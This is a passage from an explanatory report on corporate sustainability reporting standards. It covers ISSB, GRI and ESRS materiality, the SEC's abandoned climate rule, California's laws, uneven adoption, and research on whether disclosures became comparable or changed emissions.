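GRI argues that companies should report under both tests. Susanne Stormer, who chairs GRI's supervisory body, told Sustainability Online that reporting on impacts helps identify emerging risks and keeps companies accountable for their effects on people and the environment. GRI's chief executive, Robin Hodess, added that investors increasingly expect both kinds of disclosure.

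Supporters of the investors' test can reply that it gives all countries a common minimum, even if they disagree about what companies owe to people outside them, and that governments can add further requirements. They can also argue that the tests overlap in practice. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet and exposes the company to carbon taxes, so both tests lead to the same figure. By GRI's count, 75% of companies that use its standards also disclose financially material information, and 80% of those that report under the ISSB's standards refer to GRI.

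These percentages are weaker evidence of overlap than they look. They show that many companies report both kinds of information, but companies might do so because one kind doesn't cover the other. Judging by the published summary, GRI also seems to have counted a company as referring to GRI whether it used one GRI metric or fifty. Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of AI incidents with company filings is more direct evidence, and it suggests less overlap, since filings written for investors left out nearly all harms to society at large.

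The overlap seems to depend on the topic. It is strong for climate, where the same emissions figures serve both purposes, and probably weaker for topics such as river pollution or low pay among a supplier's workers. This may be why the 2024 guidance covers only climate in detail.

### Equivalence clauses

SB 261, a California law that business groups have challenged in court, requires companies that do business in the state to report their climate-related financial risks. The reports must follow the TCFD's recommendations or successor or equivalent requirements. Deloitte gives the ISSB's standards as an example of what qualifies, so a company that already reports under IFRS S2 does not need to write a second report for California. California could accept these reports easily because SB 261 and the ISSB's standards both cover risks to the company.

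The clause saves companies a good deal of work, but it makes reports less uniform than the other methods do. A company that follows IFRS S2 must disclose how much of its business is vulnerable to climate change, while one that follows the TCFD's list can choose its own metrics and leave that figure out. Both comply with SB 261, and California has no single format that would let a reader compare them.

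Some regulators and companies hope to go further, to what EY calls "passporting". A company would write one report under the ISSB's standards, without local changes, and many countries would accept it in place of a report under their own rules. Each country would have to agree formally, and some might still ask for extra disclosures or their own form of assurance. EY considers it unclear whether passporting could work for a company that also has to report under the ESRS.

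Switzerland has proposed addressing the materiality problem by letting large companies use the ESRS or any equivalent standards that apply double materiality. Deloitte gives the example of combining the ISSB's standards, which would cover risks to the company, with GRI's, which would cover its effects on others. Companies could then reuse reports they already write, but Swiss readers would have to compare ESRS reports with combined ISSB and GRI reports that use different metrics.

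The EU plans to be stricter with foreign groups. EFRAG's *Exposure Draft ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026) covers groups with more than €450 million in annual EU turnover and a sizeable subsidiary or branch there. They would report only their effects on people and the environment, starting with the 2028 financial year. EFRAG expects the rules to apply to 630 to 870 companies, most often from the US, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, according to ICAEW's *EU consults on sustainability reporting for non-EU companies*.

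A group is exempt if its parent reports under the full ESRS, or under standards that the EU has formally ruled equivalent, and meets the assurance and publication requirements. An ISSB report alone is unlikely to qualify because it omits the information that the EU wants from these groups. A report under GRI's standards alone might not qualify either, even though it covers many of the same topics as the new European report, because the draft compares foreign standards with the full ESRS, including their double materiality test.

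A Japanese manufacturer that reports under its country's ISSB-based standard would therefore have to prepare a separate report on its impacts for the EU. It could reuse its emissions figures but would need new information on, for example, the communities around its factories. The draft may still change. In December 2026, after the consultation had closed, EFRAG was examining alternative arrangements for foreign companies, according to Business Quarter's *Europe reconsiders overseas sustainability reporting requirements* (2026).

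## Why has adoption been uneven, and why was some of it reversed?

The EU has reconsidered its rules for foreign groups and cut the number of European companies that must report. The US SEC has moved to scrap its climate rule, and Brazil has made most of its ISSB-based reports optional. Over the same period, more governments have adopted the ISSB's standards.

### How many jurisdictions use the standards

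The IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions in June 2025. By May 2026 the ISSB's chair, Emmanuel Faber, put the number at 42, according to XBRL International's *ISSB passporting and growing global adoption* (2026), and in August the IFRS Foundation (2026) put it at "more than 45". These totals mix governments that already require reports with those that have only announced plans. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) lists 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards by 22 July and 11 that planned to. The 35 include places where reporting is voluntary. The foundation expects companies in only 18 jurisdictions to be issuing reports by 2027.

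Deloitte uses a narrower definition of adoption and gives start dates, so its list shows where a duty to report already applies.

| Status in July 2026 | Jurisdictions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, and the first mandatory period has begun | Australia, Bangladesh, Chile, Costa Rica, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, Philippines, Qatar, Rwanda, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Tanzania, Türkiye | 16 |
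| Adopted, but starting between 2027 and 2029 | Bolivia, Brazil (now mostly optional), Ghana, Jordan, Nigeria, Peru, South Korea, Thailand, Uganda | 9 |
| Local standards issued, but not yet classed as adopted | Canada, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, UK | 5 |
| Proposed or promised | Ethiopia, Kenya, Maldives, Nepal, New Zealand, Zimbabwe | 6 |

Even where reporting has begun, it may cover few companies. Bangladesh requires it only from banks and finance companies, and Japan started with companies worth at least 1 trillion yen on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Prime Market. Peru's rules will apply to large companies that its regulators don't supervise. For now, the rules exclude listed companies, banks, insurers and pension funds, even though the ISSB wrote its standards for investors.

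Many governments also adopt only part of the standards, at least at first. Singapore, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Jordan start with climate, and New Zealand proposes to adopt IFRS S2 with only the climate-related parts of IFRS S1. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) reports that Australia removed the references to industry-specific climate metrics.

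GDP figures can hide these differences. Umesh (2026), in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA*, reports an accounting body's estimate that adopters in the region produce about 47% of global GDP. That total includes mainland China, which has set no start date.

### The American rule that never took effect

The SEC adopted its climate rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. The rule applied to nearly all public companies and covered greenhouse gas emissions, the management of climate risks and the effects of severe weather on financial statements.

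Opponents went to court within days. The Climate Litigation Database's *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission* records that two oilfield services companies won a temporary halt on 15 March. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then took over all the cases. Republican attorneys general and business groups argued that the SEC had no authority to issue the rule. Two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, also filed challenges. On 4 April the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided.

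The court never decided the case. On 27 March 2025, the SEC, by then under Republican control, voted to stop defending the rule. In July it told the court that it would not reconsider the rule and asked for a judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*. In September the court instead put the case on hold until the SEC either defended the rule or formally reconsidered it by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. In May 2026 the challengers asked the court to restart the case, but it declined.

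On 29 May the SEC proposed to rescind the rule entirely. Comments closed on 3 August. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expected a final vote later in the year, but there were no reports of one by early December. The rule therefore remains in the regulations, though no company has ever had to follow it.

The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the rules exceeded the powers Congress gave the commission and were bad policy in any case. In the SEC's view, existing law already makes companies disclose climate information that is material to them. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) warns that if courts accept the SEC's view of its powers, any disclosure rule without a close link to financial information or to a specific statutory provision would be at risk. A future SEC rule on AI risks would be open to the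 same objection, especially if it asked about harm to people other than investors.

### Cuts in Europe and Brazil

The EU's law took effect, and legislators then cut it back. Since 18 March 2026, EU companies have had to report only if they have more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million in turnover. The companies that started first must still report for 2025 and 2026, unless their national government exempts those below the new thresholds. A company with 800 employees may therefore have built a reporting system and published a statement before its government allowed it to stop.

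The EU said it made the cuts to reduce the administrative burden on companies, and it also shortened the standards. But not all European businesses wanted to move closer to the ISSB. In April 2026, regulators suggested letting companies combine European and ISSB disclosures in one report. The French employers' federation and the French Banking Federation were among those who feared a two-tier system in which financial topics would count for more. The regulators dropped the idea within weeks.

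Brazil dropped most of its reporting mandate before the first mandatory reports were due. It had planned to require listed companies to report for 2026, with publication in 2027. In June 2026 its securities regulator changed this to "comply or explain", so a company can decline to report if it announces its reasons. The regulator wanted companies to be free to weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs. Companies that do report must still use the ISSB-based standards and continue for three years, and the central bank still requires reports from larger financial institutions.

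### California's laws in court

California enacted two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires large companies to report their emissions, starting with Scopes 1 and 2 on 10 November 2026 and adding Scope 3 in 2027. The first reports under SB 261, the law on climate-related financial risks, were due by 1 January 2026.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged both laws, arguing that they violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak on a contested subject. On 18 November 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused SB 261 pending an appeal but did not pause SB 253, according to BDO's *Sustainability Reporting Jurisdictional Update* (2026). The appeal was due to be heard on 9 January 2026. In late August, S&P Global still described SB 261 as on hold, with companies free to report voluntarily.

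In free-speech cases, American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make businesses state plain facts than of rules that make them express opinions. An emissions figure in tonnes looks more like a plain fact than a company's account of how climate change could harm it, which may be why the court paused only SB 261. Timing could explain this equally well, because companies had only about six weeks left to publish their SB 261 reports.

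### What reporting costs and who benefits

The SEC estimates that scrapping its rule could save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years, according to the law firm Fenwick. It had originally put the annual cost per company at anything from under $197,000 to over $739,000. If every company paid $739,000, the total would correspond to about 6,600 companies:

$4.9 billion ÷ $739,000 ≈ 6,600

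These figures are forecasts of what companies would have spent, converted into equal yearly amounts. They can't be checked against actual spending because the rule never took effect. A company's actual savings would depend on its other reporting requirements. A manufacturer that must calculate its emissions for California would still pay for most of that work if the federal rule disappeared.

The SEC also argues that the rule would make it harder for companies to raise money and would discourage them from listing publicly. A company that finds public reporting too expensive can stay private, and investors would then learn less about it.

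Investors who support the rule reply that the information is expensive to get in any other way. Nina Chen, the climate finance officer for New York City's comptroller, says in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) that the city's pension funds can have their asset managers question companies directly, but that this is costly and inefficient. Smaller investors may get no answer at all. *SEC Moves Toward Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rule, Retreating Further From Investor Protection* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that Ceres, a non-profit that campaigns for climate disclosure, found near-unanimous support for standardised reports among hundreds of institutional investors who commented on the SEC's original proposal. Investors who comment may care more about climate than most, so this does not show what a typical investor would pay for.

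Much of the disagreement is about whether the general duty to disclose material risks is enough. The complaints the TCFD recorded in 2017 suggest that this duty alone did not make reports comparable. The SEC could still be right that comparable reports are not worth their cost, but the savings estimate alone can't show that.

Reversals also waste money that companies have spent on compliance. In its proposal, the SEC asks companies what they spent preparing for the rule while it was suspended, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Holland & Knight advised companies not to dismantle their systems before the final vote. Companies that prepared early lose the most when a regulator withdraws a rule, which gives all companies a reason to wait before preparing for the next one.

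### Lighter requirements and a smaller board

To give companies time to adapt, the ISSB lets them report on climate alone and leave out Scope 3 emissions in their first year. Regulators have often allowed longer. The UK removed these reliefs from its own version of the standards, but its financial regulator set a slower timetable for listed companies. It covers Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2028, Scope 3 from 2029 and other sustainability topics from 2030, all on a "comply or explain" basis.

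The ISSB has been similarly cautious about new subjects. In April 2026 it decided to put its planned requirements on nature into a practice statement. Companies can claim to comply with the standards without following the statement, unless their own government makes it mandatory. Countries that have just written IFRS S1 and S2 into law therefore don't have to change their laws again.

Regulators who use the standards also want to reduce the legal risk. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026), they discussed safe harbours, which protect companies from lawsuits over forecasts made in good faith, at a meeting in London in July. They also set up a group to work out how passporting would operate.

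The ISSB itself faces cuts for financial reasons. In August 2026, the foundation's trustees proposed reducing both the ISSB and the IASB from 14 members to between eight and 12, and they expect each to have 10 from 2028. The ISSB's start-up funding was due to run out in 2026, and only a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the foundation's accounting standards help to pay for the IASB, as AB magazine reports. The trustees have since secured enough money from philanthropies, governments and others to pay for the ISSB's priorities through 2031. They also plan to open an office in Geneva in 2027 as the ISSB's seat.

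Smaller boards need different voting rules. Under the current rules, a board of 10 needs eight votes to issue a standard, so three members can block one. The trustees propose a simple majority plus one, or seven votes out of 10 (IFRS Foundation, 2026). They accept that members of smaller boards will probably come from fewer countries, though members do not formally represent their countries. Comments closed on 16 November, and the trustees must now decide whether to change the plan.

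### Why some adoptions have lasted

A government's reason for adopting the standards seems to affect whether it keeps them. A guide described by the IFRS Foundation (2025) lists better-informed investors and lower reporting costs among jurisdictions' reasons. TriplePundit adds that governments see the ISSB's standards as neutral because they come from neither the US nor the EU. New Zealand wants to replace its own climate standard with one built on IFRS S2 because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as one market. A country that adopts the standards to attract foreign money could lose some of it by dropping them. The US probably has less to lose, because investors can hardly avoid its markets. Brazil is a partial exception because it wants foreign investment but still made reporting optional.

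Starting with few companies may also help. South Korea first planned to begin with listed companies that had at least 30 trillion won in assets. In July 2026 it lowered the threshold to 10 trillion, after conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and made energy risk more pressing. The EU started with a broad law and then had to cut it back.

Disclosure rules are harder to reverse when a legislature has passed them. The SEC based its climate disclosure rule on general powers in laws from 1933 and 1934, so a new majority on the commission could abandon the rule without asking Congress. California's regulators can't do the same with SB 253 and SB 261, because the legislature passed them. But legislators can change their minds too, as the EU's did.

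Most adoptions are too recent to show which of these factors matters most. The SEC and Brazil's securities regulator retreated before companies had to publish their first reports, when few people were relying on those reports. In July 2026, eight other jurisdictions on Deloitte's list had adopted the standards but not yet reached their first mandatory reporting period.

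## Did sustainability disclosures become comparable?

Governments adopted the ISSB's standards partly so that investors could compare companies across borders. More companies now cover the same topics under similar headings, but their numbers often differ for reasons that have little to do with the companies themselves. This is true even of greenhouse gas emissions, which should be among the easiest to compare because companies can count them in tonnes.

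### Three answers for one factory

Most companies that publish emissions figures use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development first published in 2001. The protocol introduced the three scopes that the TCFD later used: a company's own emissions (Scope 1), those from the energy it buys (Scope 2) and those from the rest of its value chain (Scope 3). A power station's Scope 1 emissions are therefore its customers' Scope 2 emissions, so adding up several companies' totals may count the same tonne more than once.

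Scope 1 is usually the simplest to calculate, because a company can multiply the fuel it burned by the carbon dioxide that each litre or tonne gives off. For Scope 2, the protocol has two methods. Under the location-based method, a company multiplies the electricity it used by the average emissions of the local grid. A factory that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh would report:

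100,000 MWh × 0.4 tonnes per MWh = 40,000 tonnes

Under the market-based method, the company counts the emissions of the electricity it has contracted to buy. Wind and solar farms can sell certificates, each representing one MWh of renewable electricity, separately from the electricity itself. If the factory buys 100,000 of them, it can report:

100,000 MWh × 0 tonnes per MWh = 0 tonnes

The factory still runs on the same electricity from the same grid. If it buys no certificates, it should use the "residual mix", the average emissions rate of electricity that nobody has claimed through a certificate. Where many other companies have bought certificates, that rate might be 0.5 tonnes per MWh, and the factory would report 50,000 tonnes.

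Unlike the location-based method, the market-based method gives credit to a company that signs a long contract to buy power from a planned wind farm, which may help to get the farm built. But it counts the same zero emissions for a company that buys cheap certificates from an old dam that would have run anyway.

The protocol calls for both figures wherever such certificates are sold, and so did the first European standards. IFRS S2 requires only the location-based figure, plus any information readers need about the company's energy contracts. Investors who find a single "Scope 2" number in a database can't interpret it until they know which method produced it.

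Scope 3 figures are less reliable still, because the company needs data on farms, lorries and fridges that it doesn't own. Suppose a drinks maker spends €10 million a year on sugar. It could multiply that by an industry average of, say, 1.5 kg of carbon dioxide per euro and report 15,000 tonnes. Or it could ask its growers, who might have measured 9,000 tonnes. The first figure goes up when sugar gets more expensive and stays the same when the growers cut their emissions. In Singapore, most listed companies have begun basic climate reporting, but Eco-Business' *Scope 3 a 'critical weak link'* describes a study that found Scope 3 reporting lagged.

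### Why rating agencies disagree

Outsiders also disagree about the same companies. ESG rating agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance, mostly for investors. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the scores that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Credit ratings from different agencies, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99.

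To explain the gap, Berg and his co-authors obtained the 709 indicators behind the scores and sorted them into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They then estimated how much each category counted towards each agency's score, which let them reproduce the scores with 79–99% accuracy. They used this model to divide the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | What the agencies do | Example | Share |
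|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Judge the same thing by different indicators | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of labour court cases | 56% |
| Scope (unrelated to emissions scopes) | Consider different things | One includes lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Give the same things different importance | One counts labour practices for more than lobbying | 6% |

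Even if rating agencies agreed on which topics to cover and how to weight them, they would still disagree a good deal, because they measure the same topics differently. Part of this difference comes from the agencies' general impressions of a company. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others too, and this tendency explained 15% of the variation in category scores.

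The split depends on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies had no indicators in common. But they got consistent results when they sorted the indicators by SASB's categories instead, and very similar results with data from 2017. A bigger limitation is that the scores predate the TCFD's recommendations and the ISSB's standards. They show how much disagreement shared standards had to reduce, but not whether the standards reduced it.

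Berg and colleagues expected harmonised disclosure to help by giving agencies more reliable data. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, which is a reason to doubt this. The title of the American Accounting Association's summary of the published version gives the mechanism: *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*.

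For example, suppose a mining company publishes nothing about injuries, and two agencies give it a low default score. The company then reports 12 injuries for the year. One agency compares this with other mines and decides the company is unusually safe. The other compares it with eight injuries the year before and decides the company is getting worse. The disclosure has led the agencies to disagree, though their earlier agreement meant little because neither had any injury data. To agree now, they need a common way to judge the figure.

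Regulators could try to impose a common measure by standardising the ratings, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this. They argue that standardisation would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from developing a better one. They also found that the existing scores, though noisy, contain some information about stock returns.

### More companies cover the same topics

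Coverage has improved. The TCFD (2023) found that 58% of companies reported on at least five of its 11 items for the 2022 financial year, up from 18% for 2020. The share that described climate-related risks or opportunities rose by 26 percentage points, and the shares that described board oversight and climate targets rose by almost as much. According to Accountancy Age's *TCFD* (2023), the average company covered 5.3 items, up from 3.2.

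Only 4% of companies covered all 11 of the TCFD's recommended disclosures, and two companies that each cover five may have none in common. Companies were four times as likely to put them in sustainability and annual reports as in financial filings, where the TCFD had wanted them.

The IFRS Foundation took over tracking companies' climate disclosures when the TCFD closed. Its *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) covers 3,814 listed companies for the 2023 financial year. Of these, 82% reported something on at least one of the TCFD's 11 recommended disclosures, but fewer than 3% of that group covered all 11.

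Companies are also starting to choose the same standards. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies surveyed about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions, and IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) reports the results. In 2024, 97% of the companies disclosed some sustainability information. A third of those said they used the ISSB's standards or planned to, up from 16% a year earlier, and 20% said the same of the European standards. References to the TCFD, GRI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals all fell, but each by less than ten percentage points.

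Companies still cite the older schemes. In the US, 86% of companies cited several schemes in 2024, down from 94% in 2023, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *ESG assurance practices continue to evolve* (2026). Citations of SASB fell from 92% to 86% and of the Sustainable Development Goals from 71% to 59%. The survey counts mentions, including of standards that companies only plan to use, and a company can mention a standard without following much of it. The survey also predates most of the new mandatory reports, so it may understate the change.

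### Selective reporting

Companies that report voluntarily can choose the easy items. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold looked for this pattern with ClimateBERT, a language model they trained on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise text about climate risk and sort it under the TCFD's four headings. They ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that publicly supported the TCFD. The reports started before the TCFD published its recommendations in 2017, so the researchers could see what changed afterwards.

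Climate disclosures changed very little. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, by Bingler and her co-authors, found that they grew by about 1.9 percentage points as a share of the annual report between 2017 and 2020. The TCFD, which counted whether companies covered each item, had estimated an increase of 6.0 points among companies in general. Most of the growth in the paper was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies disclosed little about strategy or metrics and targets, the two headings investors need to judge their exposure. The researchers conclude that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk, and they suspect that many companies simply rearranged what they already published.

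That conclusion may be too harsh. The study covers annual reports, so it would miss climate information that a company published in a separate sustainability report. It also stops in 2020, before the large rise in coverage that the TCFD recorded over the next two years. The two estimates also measure different things. A company that replaces three vague pages with one precise table improves its report but reduces the share of its text about climate.

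Report length and writing quality can't easily explain why companies disclosed more about governance than about metrics, because neither would affect one heading more than the other. French companies published noticeably more than others, especially on strategy and metrics. France had required detailed climate-risk reporting from large financial institutions since 2016, and the researchers took the difference as an argument for mandatory rules. But France is only one country, and its companies may have differed in other ways.

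### The first mandatory reports

The first reports under mandatory standards give a better idea of what a legal duty changes. Australia's standard, AASB S2, builds on IFRS S2 and has applied to the country's largest companies for financial years starting from January 2025. *Implementation Monitoring* (2026), a paper by staff of the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB), describes the first reports from 33 listed companies.

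All 33 companies identified at least one climate-related risk, and 26 identified at least one opportunity. The number of risks ranged from one to 15, with an average of about five. A company that lists more risks isn't necessarily in more danger, because it might count floods, storms and heatwaves separately while another groups them as "extreme weather". Accounting firms that reviewed the reports also found that companies defined short, medium and long term differently, so one company's long-term risk might be medium-term for another.

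Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, reviewed some of the reports and concluded that they contained more and better information than earlier voluntary ones, and that the common requirements were making them more consistent and comparable. It also found things to correct, and reminded companies that they may not add disclaimers that conflict with the law, that extra climate material must not obscure important information, and that targets imposed by law count as climate targets too.

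Finity, an actuarial firm, reviewed 26 of the first reports. *Finity flags inconsistencies in first mandatory climate reports* (Libatique, 2026) reports that companies using the same framework produced substantially different results. According to *Early climate reports show 'analytical rigour' but lack of detail*, 24 of the 26 companies did more than the minimum analysis of climate scenarios, and 70% used three or more scenarios, but they rarely published the details. So if two companies say their strategies would survive 3°C of warming, an investor can't tell whether they tested the same thing.

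Estimates of future financial effects, such as the income that a ski resort expects to lose as winters get warmer, are even harder to compare. For *Reporting on Anticipated Financial Effects* (2026), Germany's accounting standard-setter, the DRSC, looked for these estimates in reports from the 20 largest companies in each of five countries. About three in four companies from the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye disclosed some, but only about one in four from France and Spain did. The British and Swiss companies followed the TCFD's recommendations, the Turkish ones the ISSB's standards, and the French and Spanish ones the ESRS. The ESRS let companies postpone these disclosures, and most of the French and Spanish companies did. The gap therefore reflects differences between the rules at least as much as differences between the companies, which comparable reports are supposed to avoid.

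Companies that did report future effects mostly described them in words. Some mixed future effects with current ones, and some described general market trends without explaining how these would affect their own finances. Most reports also left out information readers needed to understand the disclosure fully.

The DRSC found that companies gave figures for future effects more often in their answers to CDP's questionnaires than in their sustainability reports, so some companies had numbers that they left out of their reports. The DRSC didn't establish why. Companies may be more cautious in formal reports, where a wrong forecast could have legal consequences, or CDP may ask clearer questions. Standard-setters could improve the reports by copying CDP's questions if those are the reason, but clearer questions alone won't help much if companies fear lawsuits.

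The European standards have been more successful at getting companies to cover the same topics. EFRAG (2026) reviewed 905 sustainability statements for the 2025 financial year, the second year of reporting under the ESRS. Climate change and the company's own workforce each appeared as a material topic in 99% of them, and business conduct in 95%. The average statement shrank from 115 pages to 95. Companies named 6.4 material topics on average but set measurable targets for only 3.3, so readers have no such target to check progress against for nearly half of those topics.

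A common formula makes the gender pay gap in the European reports only partly comparable. The average unadjusted gap was 14.3%. Companies all calculate it as the difference between men's and women's average pay divided by men's average pay, so readers can set the results side by side. But the formula doesn't account for the jobs people do. An airline whose pilots are mostly men and whose cabin crew are mostly women could pay men and women equally in every job and still report a large gap. Another company could report a small gap while paying women less for the same work. Readers would need a breakdown by job to tell the two apart.

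### What happened when accounting standards spread

Climate reports under the ISSB's standards are too new to show whether a country gains anything by adopting the standards in name only. The IFRS Foundation's accounting standards, which many countries made mandatory in 2005, provide an older test. Researchers have mostly studied their effect on liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade a company's shares. When reports are poor, buyers worry that the seller knows something they don't, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens.

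*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) studied more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS. On average, liquidity improved by roughly 3–6% on the measures that showed a clear change. The gains appeared only in countries that enforced their rules strictly and gave companies reasons to be open. Several of these countries had strengthened enforcement at about the time of the switch, so the researchers warned against crediting the standards alone.

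Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effect of the standards from the effect of enforcement. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK made substantial changes to enforcement when the standards became mandatory, such as creating new supervisory agencies or starting to review companies' accounts proactively. Share liquidity rose by 18–23% in those five countries. The researchers found little sign of an increase in other countries that adopted the standards, even those with strong legal systems. Liquidity also rose in Japan, which tightened enforcement without adopting the standards.

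Another of their tests bears on comparability. Some companies had voluntarily adopted the international standards years before they had to. If common standards help investors compare companies, these early adopters should have gained wherever their competitors were forced to switch, because investors could then compare them with many more companies. But they gained only in the EU countries that had also strengthened enforcement.

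The researchers could not rule out that enforcement works better with good standards, or that other changes made at the same time, such as new audit rules, helped. Liquidity is also an indirect measure, since investors might compare companies more easily without trading more cheaply. Still, if the common standards alone had brought a large benefit, it should have shown up in more countries.

Companies in the same country can also respond quite differently to a new standard. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) divided companies that adopted the accounting standards into "serious" and "label" adopters, using signs such as whether a company's reporting changed and whether its incentives to be open became stronger. Serious adopters' shares became easier to trade and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw neither benefit. The results were similar for voluntary and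 mandatory adopters. The study doesn't prove that taking a standard seriously causes these benefits, because serious adopters may have been becoming more open anyway, with the new standards as only one part of that. But it does give investors a reason to be sceptical of the label on its own.

This suggests that how hard governments enforce the ISSB's standards may matter as much as the text they adopt. In Australia, ASIC has made a start by reading some of the first climate reports and telling companies what to correct before the next group reported.

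## Did the disclosures inform decisions or change company behaviour?

Even reports that readers can't fully compare may be useful. Investors might use them to choose shares, companies might behave differently because outsiders are watching, and regulators might learn enough to write better rules. The evidence is strongest for changes in company behaviour, because researchers can check the emissions of individual factories and power plants in official records.

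### What investors did with the information

In *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*, Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2026) tested whether laws and stock exchange rules requiring environmental, social and governance reporting affect share liquidity, the measure used in the studies of accounting standards. They followed 17,680 companies from 2002 to 2020 in 65 countries, 38 of which introduced such a rule. After a rule was introduced, the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares narrowed by 8.4% on average, for example from €1.00 to about 92 cents. This is about half the improvement researchers found when EU countries adopted international accounting standards.

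The effect was almost three times as strong when a government issued the rule as when a stock exchange did. It was also around 50% stronger where companies couldn't opt out by explaining why, as they now can in Brazil. Even the weaker rules seemed better than none. The results on enforcement were less like those for accounting. Strong social and environmental norms increased the benefit, but there was weaker evidence that good courts and government agencies did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that countries have little experience of auditing this kind of report or enforcing the rules on it.

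Liquidity had begun to improve before the rules arrived, so something else may have been responsible. The early improvement became statistically indistinguishable from zero when the researchers excluded countries that had first promoted voluntary reporting and used a more closely matched comparison group. They also found little sign that scandals, economic conditions or public interest in these topics explained the result.

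Still, investors can trade shares more cheaply without changing which shares they choose. Krueger and colleagues found larger liquidity gains at companies whose shareholders included more signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment, who publicly commit to considering sustainability issues. This is consistent with some investors using the reports. *Economic Consequences of Mandatory ESG Reporting* (2024) studied Chile, where the largest companies had to report under the SASB Standards in 2023. It found that share prices responded more strongly to those companies' annual reports, but liquidity didn't change. This early evidence from one country suggests that investors can learn from a report without its affecting liquidity, the measure most researchers use.

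Evidence on whether investors respond to emissions figures is mixed. *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites a 2014 estimate by Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz that a company's market value was $212 lower for every additional tonne of carbon it disclosed. But heavy emitters may differ from other companies in other ways that investors dislike. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that shares in companies with high emissions for their size did no worse than shares in other companies around January 2012, when the US government first published emissions from thousands of industrial sites.

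Investors may have found the American data too awkward to use. The government published them by site, and Tomar estimates that it took 50 to 100 hours to find out who ultimately owned the sites and what kind of owner each had. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2009 survey in which British fund managers gave other reasons for not relying on voluntary emissions figures. They complained that companies had no detailed rules on how to calculate the figures or which operations to include, and that nobody independent checked them.

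### How much companies cut their emissions

Downar and colleagues studied a 2013 rule that made British listed companies publish their total emissions in their annual reports. Tomar studied the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which collects emissions figures from sites, most of which emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the same programme's effect on power plants, which Tomar left out.

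All three papers use difference-in-differences, in which researchers measure how emissions changed where a rule applied and subtract the change at similar companies or sites where it didn't. If British companies cut their emissions by 12% while their European peers cut theirs by 4%, the researchers attribute the other eight percentage points to the rule. This works only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

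| Study | Covered by the rule | Comparison group | Years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | 24 UK listed companies | About 100 listed companies in other EU countries | 2009–2018 | Emissions about 8% lower |
| Tomar | US industrial sites | Canadian industrial sites, which already published their emissions | 2010–2013 | Emissions 7.9% lower |
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants in the programme | US power plants outside it | 2004–2018 | 7% less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity |

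The British result is surprising because the rule revealed little new information. The companies' large European sites were already in the EU's carbon trading system, which published each site's emissions. More than two-thirds of the companies also answered CDP's questionnaires. The rule mainly saved readers from having to find out which company owned which site and add up the figures. Downar and colleagues think managers feared being shamed by a single total in the annual report, because they expected customers, staff and investors to notice it.

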